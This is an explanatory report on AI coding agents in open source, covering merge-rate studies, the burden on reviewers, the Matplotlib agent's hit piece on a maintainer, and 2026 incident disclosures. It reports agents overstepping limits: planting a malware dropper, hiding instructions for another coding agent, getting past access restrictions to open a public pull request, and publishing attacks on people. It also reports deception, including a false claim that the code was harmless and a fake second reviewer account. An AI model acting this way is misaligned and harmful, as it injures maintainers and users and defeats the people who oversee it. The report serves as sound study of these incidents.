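AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests created up to August 2025, covers more tools, including Copilot (GitHub's own coding assistant), Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Devin (an agent sold as an automated software engineer). In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) calculated acceptance rates for AIDev projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, often used to measure popularity), excluding pull requests that were still open.

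| Opened with | Closed pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% |
| No agent label | 6,149 | 82.6% |

Codex accounts for two thirds of the agent pull requests, so it largely determines any overall average. That average is about 77% for all five agents and about 58% without Codex.

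These rates do not rank the tools by skill, partly because developers give different agents different jobs. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged 61% of Copilot's documentation changes but only 38% of its new features. Its rates are all slightly lower than the ones above because it counts open pull requests as not merged. Devin also closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, which explains about a third of its rejections in the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read.

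A rejection does not always mean that the agent failed. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests from AIDev and found a clear technical failure in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication, inactivity or being a test that nobody meant to merge. They could find no reason for the remaining 33.1%.

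The high acceptance rates and the maintainers' complaints can both be accurate, mainly because many of the agent pull requests came from a project's own developers. These developers know what the project needs, can discard a bad result before anyone else sees it, and may have the right to merge the rest. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives some idea of how common this is. For each review comment on an agent pull request, it recorded whether GitHub listed the pull request's author as an owner, member or collaborator of the project. The author had one of these roles for 43% of the comments on Claude Code pull requests, 38% for Codex and 51% for Cursor.

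The shares would probably have differed if he had counted pull requests, because most agent pull requests attract no review comments. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found no review comments on 90.6% of the agent pull requests they studied, and none on 98.2% of those from Codex. Peralta and colleagues read 167 merged Codex pull requests and found only one in which a reviewer had visibly contributed to the change. If developers were mostly merging their own agents' work, we would expect a high merge rate with hardly any discussion, although a maintainer can also read a stranger's small fix and merge it without commenting.

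Farrag's method does not work for Copilot and Devin because they open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so GitHub lists the bot as the author rather than the person who gave it the task.

Watanabe and colleagues' comparison leaves out many newcomers. They matched agent pull requests with an equal number of ordinary ones by the same author in the same project, and dropped 176 of the 743 agent pull requests because they couldn't find matches. This excluded anyone whose only contribution to a project was one agent-written change.

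A project can have a high overall merge rate even if its maintainers reject most agent pull requests from strangers. Suppose a project closes 100 agent pull requests in a month. Its own developers opened 80 and merged 72. Strangers opened the other 20, of which the project merged two. The overall merge rate is 74%, close to the AIDev average, but the maintainers rejected nine out of ten agent pull requests from strangers.

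The studies also cover different pull requests. AIDev and Watanabe and colleagues identify agent pull requests by signs such as a bot account, a branch name or a signature, so agent work without such signs is missing from the acceptance studies. Few of the flagged pull requests disclosed AI use. AIDev ends on 1 August 2025, and nearly all the flagged pull requests came later.

People also cite one practitioner's estimate that only one in ten AI-written pull requests is legitimate. That may be about right for what strangers send to a busy project, but it is far too low for agent pull requests in general.

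### Minutes to write and minutes to read

None of these studies timed the reviewers. Peralta and colleagues read merged agent pull requests and found that reviewers had given feedback on, or added their own commits to, 15.4% of them, but could not tell how much work this took. Zhong and colleagues, cited in Rahman and colleagues' survey of reviewers, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) estimated that a security bug report takes two to eight hours of work. A typical pull request should take much less.

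The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a stranger takes two minutes to point an agent at an open issue and submit the result, and a volunteer project receives 20 such pull requests in a week. The maintainer can see at once that 12 of them duplicate other work or break the build, and spends five minutes on each. The other eight look plausible, so the maintainer has to download each change, run it and compare it with the surrounding code, which takes 40 minutes per pull request.

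The senders have spent a total of 40 minutes, and the maintainer has spent 380, or more than six hours. If two of the 20 pull requests are useful and each saves the maintainer an hour of programming, the maintainer saves 120 minutes but still loses 260 overall.

The average review in this example takes 19 minutes and a useful change saves 60, so the project saves time only if more than about 32% of the pull requests are useful. If one in ten is useful, it loses time. At 80%, which is plausible for a project's own developers, it gains about 29 minutes per pull request, even if their work is no quicker to review. The example leaves out that a change the project merges usually needs a closer reading than one it rejects, and that somebody has to maintain the code afterwards. But a stranger may also fix something the maintainer would never have got round to.

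The maintainer could also close all 20 unread. At a minute each, that takes 20 minutes and saves six hours, which is a sensible choice because the maintainer loses less than by reading everything to find the two good ones. But if one of those two came from a newcomer who had spent a weekend on it, part of the loss falls on the newcomer, who gets a rejection with no explanation.

With the same invented times, the 454 flagged pull requests at Transformers would have taken between 38 and 303 hours to review, depending on how many looked plausible. The median affected repository had four or five over the two years, which would have taken about three hours at most. An average across all projects would therefore be a poor description of either repository. Raskin and colleagues similarly think the problem may be less severe across open source than it seems to the maintainers most exposed to it,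 but that those maintainers have good reason to feel overwhelmed.

### Is reviewers' attention a commons?

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues that this burden amounts to a tragedy of the commons. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in 1968 with the example of a shared pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise. The contributor gets a finished pull request and a fuller profile, while other people do the checking.

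The three researchers' evidence comes from their earlier paper, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, which analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. One post described a team of six reviewers who were receiving 30 pull requests a day. In another post, a reviewer complained that contributors were "literally just using you to do their job", because they passed each comment back to the model as the next prompt. Another developer found code that connected to nonexistent external services, along with simulated versions of those services that made the tests pass.

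The researchers chose discussions in which developers had used the phrase "AI slop". These discussions are good evidence of the kinds of harm developers notice, but they can't show how common the harm is or whether useful contributions outweigh it.

Duplicate submissions fit Hardin's model best. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, wrote in May that this had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Each sender could reasonably believe their report was worth sending. The first report of a bug may have been valuable, but the tenth adds nothing, and maintainers still have to spend time identifying it as a duplicate.

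Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Economists usually call something a commons when one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. Reviewers' time meets the first condition, since an hour spent on one pull request is not available for another. But maintainers can keep people out by ignoring a pull request, banning its sender or, since February, turning pull requests off altogether. This is a hard choice because a project that shuts out strangers also shuts out its future maintainers. Open-source projects are open to strangers on purpose, and the damage from unwanted pull requests includes what projects lose when they shut strangers out.

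A maintainer's time also renews each week, unlike an overgrazed field. A bad month of pull requests does no lasting harm if the maintainer is still there the next month. Maintainers' attention is depleted in Hardin's sense only if they give up reviewing or nobody replaces them. The Python groups that took a year off are an example of maintainers giving up reviewing. The lower merge rate for one-time contributors could eventually lead to a shortage of replacements, but most one-time contributors never became maintainers, and the study ends too soon after the change to measure a shortage years later.

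Another objection is that agents also contribute useful work to open-source projects. *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) found that the share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026 across 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages. Agents do some work that volunteers tend to put off, such as writing tests. In the sample of merged pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified, 18.8% of those from Claude Code added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the others. In one project, an agent's pull request raised test coverage from 70% to 94%.

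Baltes and colleagues accept that a contribution can improve the code if its author has verified it, but they say someone still has to review it. As long as a person must approve any part of a contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions, however good they are. curl's experience with accurate security reports supports this argument.

Agents can indirectly free up time for review. A good test finds mistakes that a reviewer would otherwise have to look for, and a maintainer who finishes a tedious job in one hour instead of four has three more hours to review other people's pull requests. Agents can also help with the review itself. Baltes and colleagues suggest using them for results that a person can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports, and warn that an AI reviewer adds work if checking its comments takes longer than reading the code. Farrag cites research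 by Song and colleagues, which found that open-source projects that adopted Copilot received more contributions but also spent more time on coordination, particularly over the work of peripheral contributors.

The commons argument is therefore strongest for unsolicited pull requests from people who will not be around to deal with the consequences. Maintainers who use agents on their own projects benefit from the code and do most of the reviewing themselves, so they have a reason to stop when the code is no longer worth reading. Strangers do not have that reason to stop. In the example of the 20 pull requests, the senders could double their output by spending another 40 minutes, and the maintainer would then have almost 13 hours of reading a week.

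## What happened when Matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and did the agent act alone?

Few senders protest when a maintainer rejects their pull request as slop. But in February 2026, after Scott Shambaugh closed an AI agent's pull request, the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him on its own blog.

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun and ran on OpenClaw. Shambaugh described the attack soon afterwards in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and wrote three more posts under the same title as he learned more. Most of the known facts come from these posts, so the main witness is also the person the agent attacked. The agent's writing, its GitHub activity and a statement by its anonymous operator help check some of what he wrote,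 but they don't settle whether the agent acted alone.

### The pull request

Shambaugh had noticed that Matplotlib could do one small operation faster. He described the change in issue 31130, with measurements, and left the work for somebody else. Willison noted that the issue was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for tasks that suit beginners. Shambaugh later said he had spent longer on the issue than the change would have taken him. He wanted to give newcomers an easy first task with a real result, and he thought that effort was wasted on an agent.

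The change made Matplotlib call a different function from NumPy, the library Python programs use for large arrays of numbers. Matplotlib had been calling column_stack, which places lists side by side as columns. NumPy normally stores a table row by row, so column_stack has to alternate between the lists as it writes, and the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 are stored as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. The replacement, vstack, copies each list whole and writes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. A second step then makes NumPy treat the rows as columns without moving any data.

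MJ Rathbun opened pull request 31132 with this replacement and claimed a 36% improvement. According to nimble, a commenter on a Lemmy forum, the number came straight from the issue. In the issue's measurements, the operation's running time fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds in one case (36% less) and from 36.47 to 27.67 microseconds in the other (24% less). nimble added that the agent had presented a cut in running time as an increase in speed, since 36% less time means 57% more speed. In both cases, each call saved less than nine microseconds, so a program would have to repeat the operation more than 100,000 times to save one second.

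Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors. DeepakNess reproduces his comment in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*. Matplotlib also required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

Shambaugh did not criticise the code when he closed the pull request. In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth the effort, so they would have rejected the change from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's second post objected that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too, and that giving a technical reason would have avoided the quarrel. But the maintainers had not yet reached their technical conclusion when the pull request was closed.

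### The attack and the apology

The agent commented on the thread about thirty minutes after the closure, according to DeepakNess. The comment addressed Shambaugh by his username, accused him of "gatekeeping behavior" and linked to a new post on the agent's blog.

Shambaugh later worked out the timing from the account's public GitHub activity. The agent started a long run of activity on the evening of Tuesday 10 February and published the attack eight hours later, in the night or early morning of Wednesday. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, also dates the closure to Wednesday. The agent opened the pull request during the same run, so less than eight hours passed between submitting it and publishing the attack.

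The post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It started from the roughly accurate point that Shambaugh had closed the pull request because an agent had sent it, and that nobody had found a fault in the code. It then claimed that the agent's work had threatened him, that he was insecure, and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". It also called him a hypocrite, citing performance changes he had submitted to Matplotlib himself. According to Shambaugh, the agent also searched the web for personal information about him, ignored the context of the decision and stated invented details as facts.

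A second post, "Two Hours of War: Fighting Open Source Gatekeeping", drew lessons from the dispute. One was that a contributor's history "can be used to highlight hypocrisy", and another was to fight back.

Shambaugh replied in the thread, explaining why the project wanted a person behind each contribution. He said the policy would change as AI became more reliable, and asked agents to read a project's guidelines before starting work. He later said he had written the reply mostly for other agents that might read the page.

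The agent then apologised in the thread and in another blog post, dated 11 February in its URL. In a copy of the post at the Longterm Wiki, the agent begins by admitting that it had "crossed a line" and correctly explains why its pull request was closed. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes its promise to read project policies before contributing and to write about the work rather than the people. The apology is weak evidence that the agent changed. Stenberg had received similar apologies from chatbots, followed by new claims to check. The attack stayed online, and MJ Rathbun kept opening pull requests in other projects.

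### Who believed the attack?

Shambaugh estimated in his second post that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, though he had not counted them systematically. He noticed that people tended to side with the agent when someone had linked directly to its blog, and less often when they had read his account or the whole GitHub thread. He thought this was because readers can take in an accusation in a minute but may need an hour to check whether it is fair.

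Some of those commenters may have known all the relevant facts and still disagreed with Matplotlib's policy, thinking it should have judged the code on its merits. Shambaugh's estimate of a quarter doesn't separate them from people who believed false claims about him.

The technology news site Ars Technica then published more false statements in an article on the episode, attributing to Shambaugh's blog several sentences he had never written, including one about agents that research individuals and publish stories about them "at scale". His blog blocks AI tools from reading it. He guessed that somebody had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had invented plausible ones when it could not open the page.

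Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. A copy that survives at *ars whoopsie* leaves open whether a person had told the agent to write the attack. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it, because the withdrawal had already led some readers to conclude that the story itself was false.

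He also asked several chatbots to research the episode, and many of them stopped partway through, which he attributed to the companies' safety filters. Two readers suggested a cause unrelated to the subject, at least for Anthropic's Claude. They said people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue.

Shambaugh thought he had limited the damage to his reputation, at least for now. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and could spend hours replying the same day. He expected later targets to be less prepared.

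### The operator's statement

The operator came forward six days after the attack in an unsigned post on the agent's blog. Posting there is good evidence that the writer controlled the agent. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* quotes the post's opening, in which the operator says a human is typing, refuses to give a name, and says the agent had been running for about two weeks.

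The operator called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. According to Shambaugh, OpenClaw ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the operator's own files, and the agent had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, which meant no single company could see everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports this switching. Shambaugh's account does not identify the models, so nobody outside the project knows which one wrote the attack.

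The agent did most of its work through scheduled tasks, which the operator had it create for itself. These tasks used GitHub's command-line tool to look for suitable projects, copy them, edit the code, open pull requests, answer issues and check for mentions of the agent. The operator also told the agent to build a website and blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. This let the operator follow the agent through the blog instead of messages.

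The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long. In some, the operator asked what code the agent had fixed or whether there was anything new on the blog. When the agent passed on a maintainer's comment, the operator typically answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported that people had reacted badly to its attack, the operator's only reply, according to the statement, was "you should act more professional".

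In the statement, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Between those denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which, taken literally, is an admission. The operator probably left out a "not", since the sentence otherwise contradicts the ones around it and the rest of the account. Shambaugh treats the passage as a denial.

The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its account was no longer active by the time of his fourth post. He asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record.

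### What the soul file contained

The operator published the agent's soul file along with the statement. The agent also posted a copy, which matched except that the last several lines were missing. Shambaugh has quoted parts of OpenClaw's default file, so readers can compare some of the lines.

| OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
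| "have opinions" | "Have strong opinions", followed by an instruction to stop hedging |
| "be resourceful before asking" | "Be resourceful", with asking as the last step |
| "be genuinely helpful" | No such line |
| "This file is yours to evolve." | The same words |

Two more entries are relevant to the attack. One, headed "Don't stand down", instructs the agent not to let humans or other AI "bully or intimidate" it when it is right. The other instructs it to champion free speech. The operator did not know when either was added to the file or changed. Another entry, "Call things out", instructs the agent to be blunt.

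These lines and the scheduled tasks make each step towards the attack easy to explain, even if nobody ordered one. A timer prompts the agent to check its mentions, and it finds Shambaugh's closing comment. Its standing instructions are to respond to people on GitHub and to blog about its dealings with them. The soul file sets the tone of the response. The comment mentions the agent's website and its status as an AI, which gives the model an obvious subject. The model can also imitate the many angry posts about gatekeepers on the internet. One reader described the result as a generic "callout" post adapted to the case.

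The file also contained restraints, including an instruction to favor charm over cruelty and an "only real rule" that began "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the document was. It contained no jailbreaks, which are elaborate prompts that people usually use to get around a model's safety training and make it misbehave. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who called the configuration very tame.

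A single incident can't show whether the "God" line, the one about standing down, or any other line influenced the agent. It might have written something similar with the default file. Researchers could test this by giving many copies of the agent the same rejection, half with the suspect lines and half without, and counting the attacks from each group. They would need to know which model the operator was using that night and what else was in the agent's memory, but the published material includes neither.

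### Shambaugh's three explanations

In his fourth post Shambaugh set out three ways the attack could have come about and gave his odds for each.

He thought there was a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing it, reading the text or approving it. He considered two possible origins for the soul file in this case. The operator may have written it more or less as published, which would make a combative agent a predictable result of carelessness. Or the agent may have rewritten it over time, each edit influencing the next, until it contained lines that nobody had chosen. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two.

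Another 20% was for the possibility that the operator directed the attack, either by asking for it or by seeing it develop and allowing it. The remaining 5% was for the possibility that no agent was involved, and a human posing as an AI wrote the post or generated it in an ordinary chat session.

These are one man's judgements, and he did not derive them from a calculation. The evidence behind them varies a lot in strength. A fact helps to separate two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other. If A stands for autonomous action, D for direction by the operator and E for a piece of evidence, then

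P(A | E) / P(D | E) = P(A) / P(D) × P(E | A) / P(E | D).

Shambaugh's final odds of 75 to 20 make the ratio on the left 3.75. Evidence that is equally likely under A and D makes the last fraction 1, so it doesn't change the ratio.

### What the 59 hours show

The best-documented fact is that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The pull request, the attack and the apology all fall within that period. One person could not have done this by hand, so the record is strong evidence against a human posing as an AI.

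The GitHub activity does very little to separate the other two explanations. An agent that runs on timers for three days leaves the same public trace whether or not its operator sends it one message in the eighth hour. In his third post, Shambaugh called the activity good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, but GitHub's data doesn't cover the private channel through which the operator would have sent an order.

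The same limit applies to much of his other evidence. The agent researched its target and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than a person could have. Its prose reads like a language model's, while the operator's statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. The statement also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. All this indicates that a model wrote the attack, but a model would also have written it if the operator had asked for one.

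The agent commented about half an hour after the closure, which is weak evidence that it acted alone. To direct the attack, the operator would have had to notice the closure and send an instruction within that time, at night by Shambaugh's reckoning. A timer could have triggered the agent at any hour, and OpenClaw's default heartbeat runs about every thirty minutes. But nobody has published how often MJ Rathbun's own tasks ran, and it may have been afternoon where the operator lives. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and chose not to share them.

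The agent's later behaviour also slightly suggests that it acted alone. It apologised within a day and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if an operator wanted to cause trouble. An operator would also have had little reason to expect a blog post about a tiny code change to become famous. Somebody did create a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News, but Shambaugh suspects strangers who wanted to profit from the publicity, and the timing fits that explanation better than a plan.

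The operator's denial is weak evidence of innocence, because an anonymous person loses nothing by denying involvement. Suppose an innocent operator would deny it 95% of the time and a guilty one 80%. Someone who had thought innocence and guilt equally likely would then put the chance of innocence at about 54%. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a small shift.

The agent's own testimony is even weaker evidence. In a comment quoted in the third post, it said that after the Matplotlib incident its operator had told it not to waste time arguing with maintainers. But in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance. A model has no access to its past except through the files and messages it receives, and by then strangers were adding to those. A reader of the third post noticed many prompt injection attempts on the agent's pages, meaning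 text written to make the agent follow a stranger's instructions.

### The sceptics' case

Gizmodo found an earlier entry on the agent's blog, titled "Today's Topic", that was a template with bracketed gaps for the subject learned and the most interesting finding. To Gizmodo, this suggested that someone was instructing the agent to blog. The operator's statement later confirmed that the agent had standing orders to write about its work. The template is therefore as consistent with the agent turning the rejection into its next scheduled post as with the operator dictating that post.

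Daniel Feenberg raised a more basic objection in a comment under *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), saying that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that the public evidence doesn't include the prompt. But he went too far in adding that there was no evidence of unsupervised action. The 59 hours are some evidence, though of how the agent generally worked rather than of how it produced this one post.

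Another sceptic, a reader of the fourth post named Évelyne, found the attack too different in tone from the rest of the blog and suspected an operator who was role-playing through the agent. An operator who identified with the character could have taken the rejection personally and replied through it. A different reader disputed Shambaugh's argument that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when used through their own websites. This reader wrote that a person would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, not for a hit piece.

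Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The operator said MJ Rathbun had visited Moltbook early on. Shambaugh lists the study as support for the theory that a human acted without an agent. He also notes that it may have counted people who prompted a real agent, and those cases would instead support the theory that the operator directed MJ Rathbun. The sceptics' best argument is probably that if people often speak through their agents on Moltbook, one of them could have done so here.

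Another possibility falls between Shambaugh's first two categories. The operator admits to answering many of the agent's messages about maintainers' comments with some version of "you respond". If the agent reported the closure and got that reply, the operator knew about the dispute and told the agent to deal with it, but did not ask for an attack or know that one would follow. The operator's description of the usual routine makes this quite plausible. Shambaugh would presumably count it as autonomous, while a sceptic could reasonably call it an instruction.

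Based on the public evidence, a real agent almost certainly wrote and published the attack, probably without a specific order to do so. The second conclusion rests partly on an anonymous person's word. In March, Axios still wrote that an agent had "allegedly" produced the post.

### Which logs would settle it?

The most useful record would be the transcript of the agent's session on the night of the attack, which would include both the operator's messages and the scheduled prompts. If the agent acted alone, the transcript would show a scheduled prompt, followed by the agent reading the closing comment, searching for Shambaugh and uploading the post, with no message from the operator in between. If the operator ordered the attack, or just wrote "you respond", that message would appear before the upload.

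The operator could publish the transcript but could also alter it first. A copy held by the model provider would be more convincing, because the provider receives the whole prompt with every request, including the soul file as it stood at that moment. Because the agent rotated between providers, somebody would first have to find out which company handled the requests that night. If the operator was running an open model on their own machine at the time, no provider has a copy.

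Records from the messaging app would show when the operator wrote to the agent. GitHub's private access logs would be less useful, because they could show that the same computer sent the pull request and the attack, but not what prompted either.

Finding out who wrote the soul file would require its earlier versions, the date of each change, and a record of whether the agent's editing tool made it. Shambaugh asked for this history in his third post. The operator published only the final text. The history would show whether the agent added "Don't stand down" itself, and whether it followed the file's rule to tell the user about any change.

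### Does the answer change the danger?

Shambaugh finds the attack alarming whether the operator ordered it or the agent acted alone, and his second post calls this "a distinction with little difference". If the operator ordered it, he argues, anyone can now produce targeted harassment with little effort and without being traced. If the agent acted alone, software attacked a person who stood in the way of its goal.

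He is largely right about the effect on the person under attack. The post was equally public and false whether or not the agent acted alone, and Shambaugh spent the same hours answering it. An employer who later searches for his name will find the same accusations.

The two explanations imply different numbers of future attacks. The number of directed attacks depends on how many people want to harass someone, and agents let each of them do more of it. Autonomous attacks can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50,000 unattended agents each have 20 pull requests rejected a month. If one in 100,000 of those million rejections led to an attack, agents would attack ten maintainers a month.

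The remedies also depend on whether the operator wanted an attack. An operator who did not want one has good reason to accept a setting that holds public posts for approval, or a default soul file that forbids writing about named people, while one who did would turn off the setting and delete the file. Fear of exposure could deter a malicious operator, but it does less to restrain someone who doesn't know what their agent is doing.

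Shambaugh's summary also depends on whether the agent acted alone. Each of his posts opens by stating that an agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack, and calls it a first case of misaligned AI behaviour outside the laboratory. He compares it with Anthropic's internal tests, in which models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic described those scenarios as contrived. If the operator ordered the attack, the comparison is much weaker, because the agent was doing what its user wanted. The incident would still show a different kind of failure, in that the model wrote the attack rather than refusing.

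Even if the agent acted alone, its attack was an attempt to shame a maintainer into changing his mind, not blackmail. The agent made no threat, had no secret to reveal, and published its accusations straight away. Shambaugh worries that another agent might find something damaging and make a demand before publishing it.

A model wrote the text under either explanation, so a model that declined to write personal attacks on private individuals would have stopped it. But the operator could choose among several models and needed only one that would comply.

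## Have other agents acted on open-source communities without being told to?

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents they were running had done things on public open-source sites that nobody had asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an agent that tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project. OpenAI described a pull request that should have stayed inside the company, and Anthropic described a malicious package in the public index of Python software. Unlike in the Matplotlib case, the organisations reporting the incidents ran the agents themselves, so they could check what they had told the agents to do.

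### A false fix for myNetwork

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks where an agent must break into a system and find protected data. During one of these tests in late July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 found a web domain in the network's records, and a real developer used the same domain for email. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting this developer's open-source projects.

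One target was myNetwork, a network scanning program. Under the name miraholt31, the agent opened a pull request that it presented as a crash fix. The change contained a dropper, a small piece of code that installs malware. It also emailed two developers, and some of the emails contained malicious downloads. In myPhotos, another project by myNetwork's developer, the agent opened an issue with hidden instructions for the developer's coding agent.

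Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, spotted the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that its code was harmless, edited the pull request, and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It then created a second account and posed as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The model planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second opinion so that it would look independent.

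Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, credits a human maintainer with catching the code, though Demir seems to have noticed it first. AISI found no resulting harm, but the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a user suspicious of the code, presumably Demir, tested it.

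In a Reuters interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, Demir said he had thought he was arguing with a human until AISI contacted him. He had found the project while trying to build a GitHub portfolio after being turned down for more than 20 internships. Maintainers blame portfolio-building for many careless pull requests, but in this case it led him to check a change that nobody had asked him to read.

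### The test conditions

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

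To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from using a model for hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their attacks off the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. AISI's general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

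Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. AISI acknowledges that the conditions don't reflect how the public uses these models, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. An ordinary user's agent normally has the filters on and hasn't been told to break into anything. Both differences make an attempt to plant malware much less likely.

The other conditions, open internet access and nobody watching, are normal for an unattended agent such as MJ Rathbun, the agent in the Matplotlib case. A filter designed to stop hacking might not stop a false second opinion or an insulting blog post, since neither needs to contain malicious code.

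### Did the agent know the maintainer was real?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken, clearer information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI in a simulation.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the agent's software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue while another program simulated the results of its actions.

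The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four added pieces of information about the maintainer, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it did so in only three of 25 trials.

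Järviniemi and colleagues think this points to motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue the task. For example, the repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Human developers who use Claude Code have such files too. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would be unlikely if the mistakes were random. However, much of this evidence comes from the model's own explanations, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

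The researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, again with the filters off. Each challenge opened with an account of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

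The models with low rates aren't necessarily safer. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was a test of their behaviour, and they may act differently when they don't suspect one. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked an easier target. GPT-6 Astra's rate could be too high, because in 89% of trials it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

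### A pull request meant for Slack

An OpenAI agent made a useful contribution, with no malware involved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the agent, an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, it found a significant improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark on GitHub in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

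OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions for participants, which were to submit results as a pull request. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

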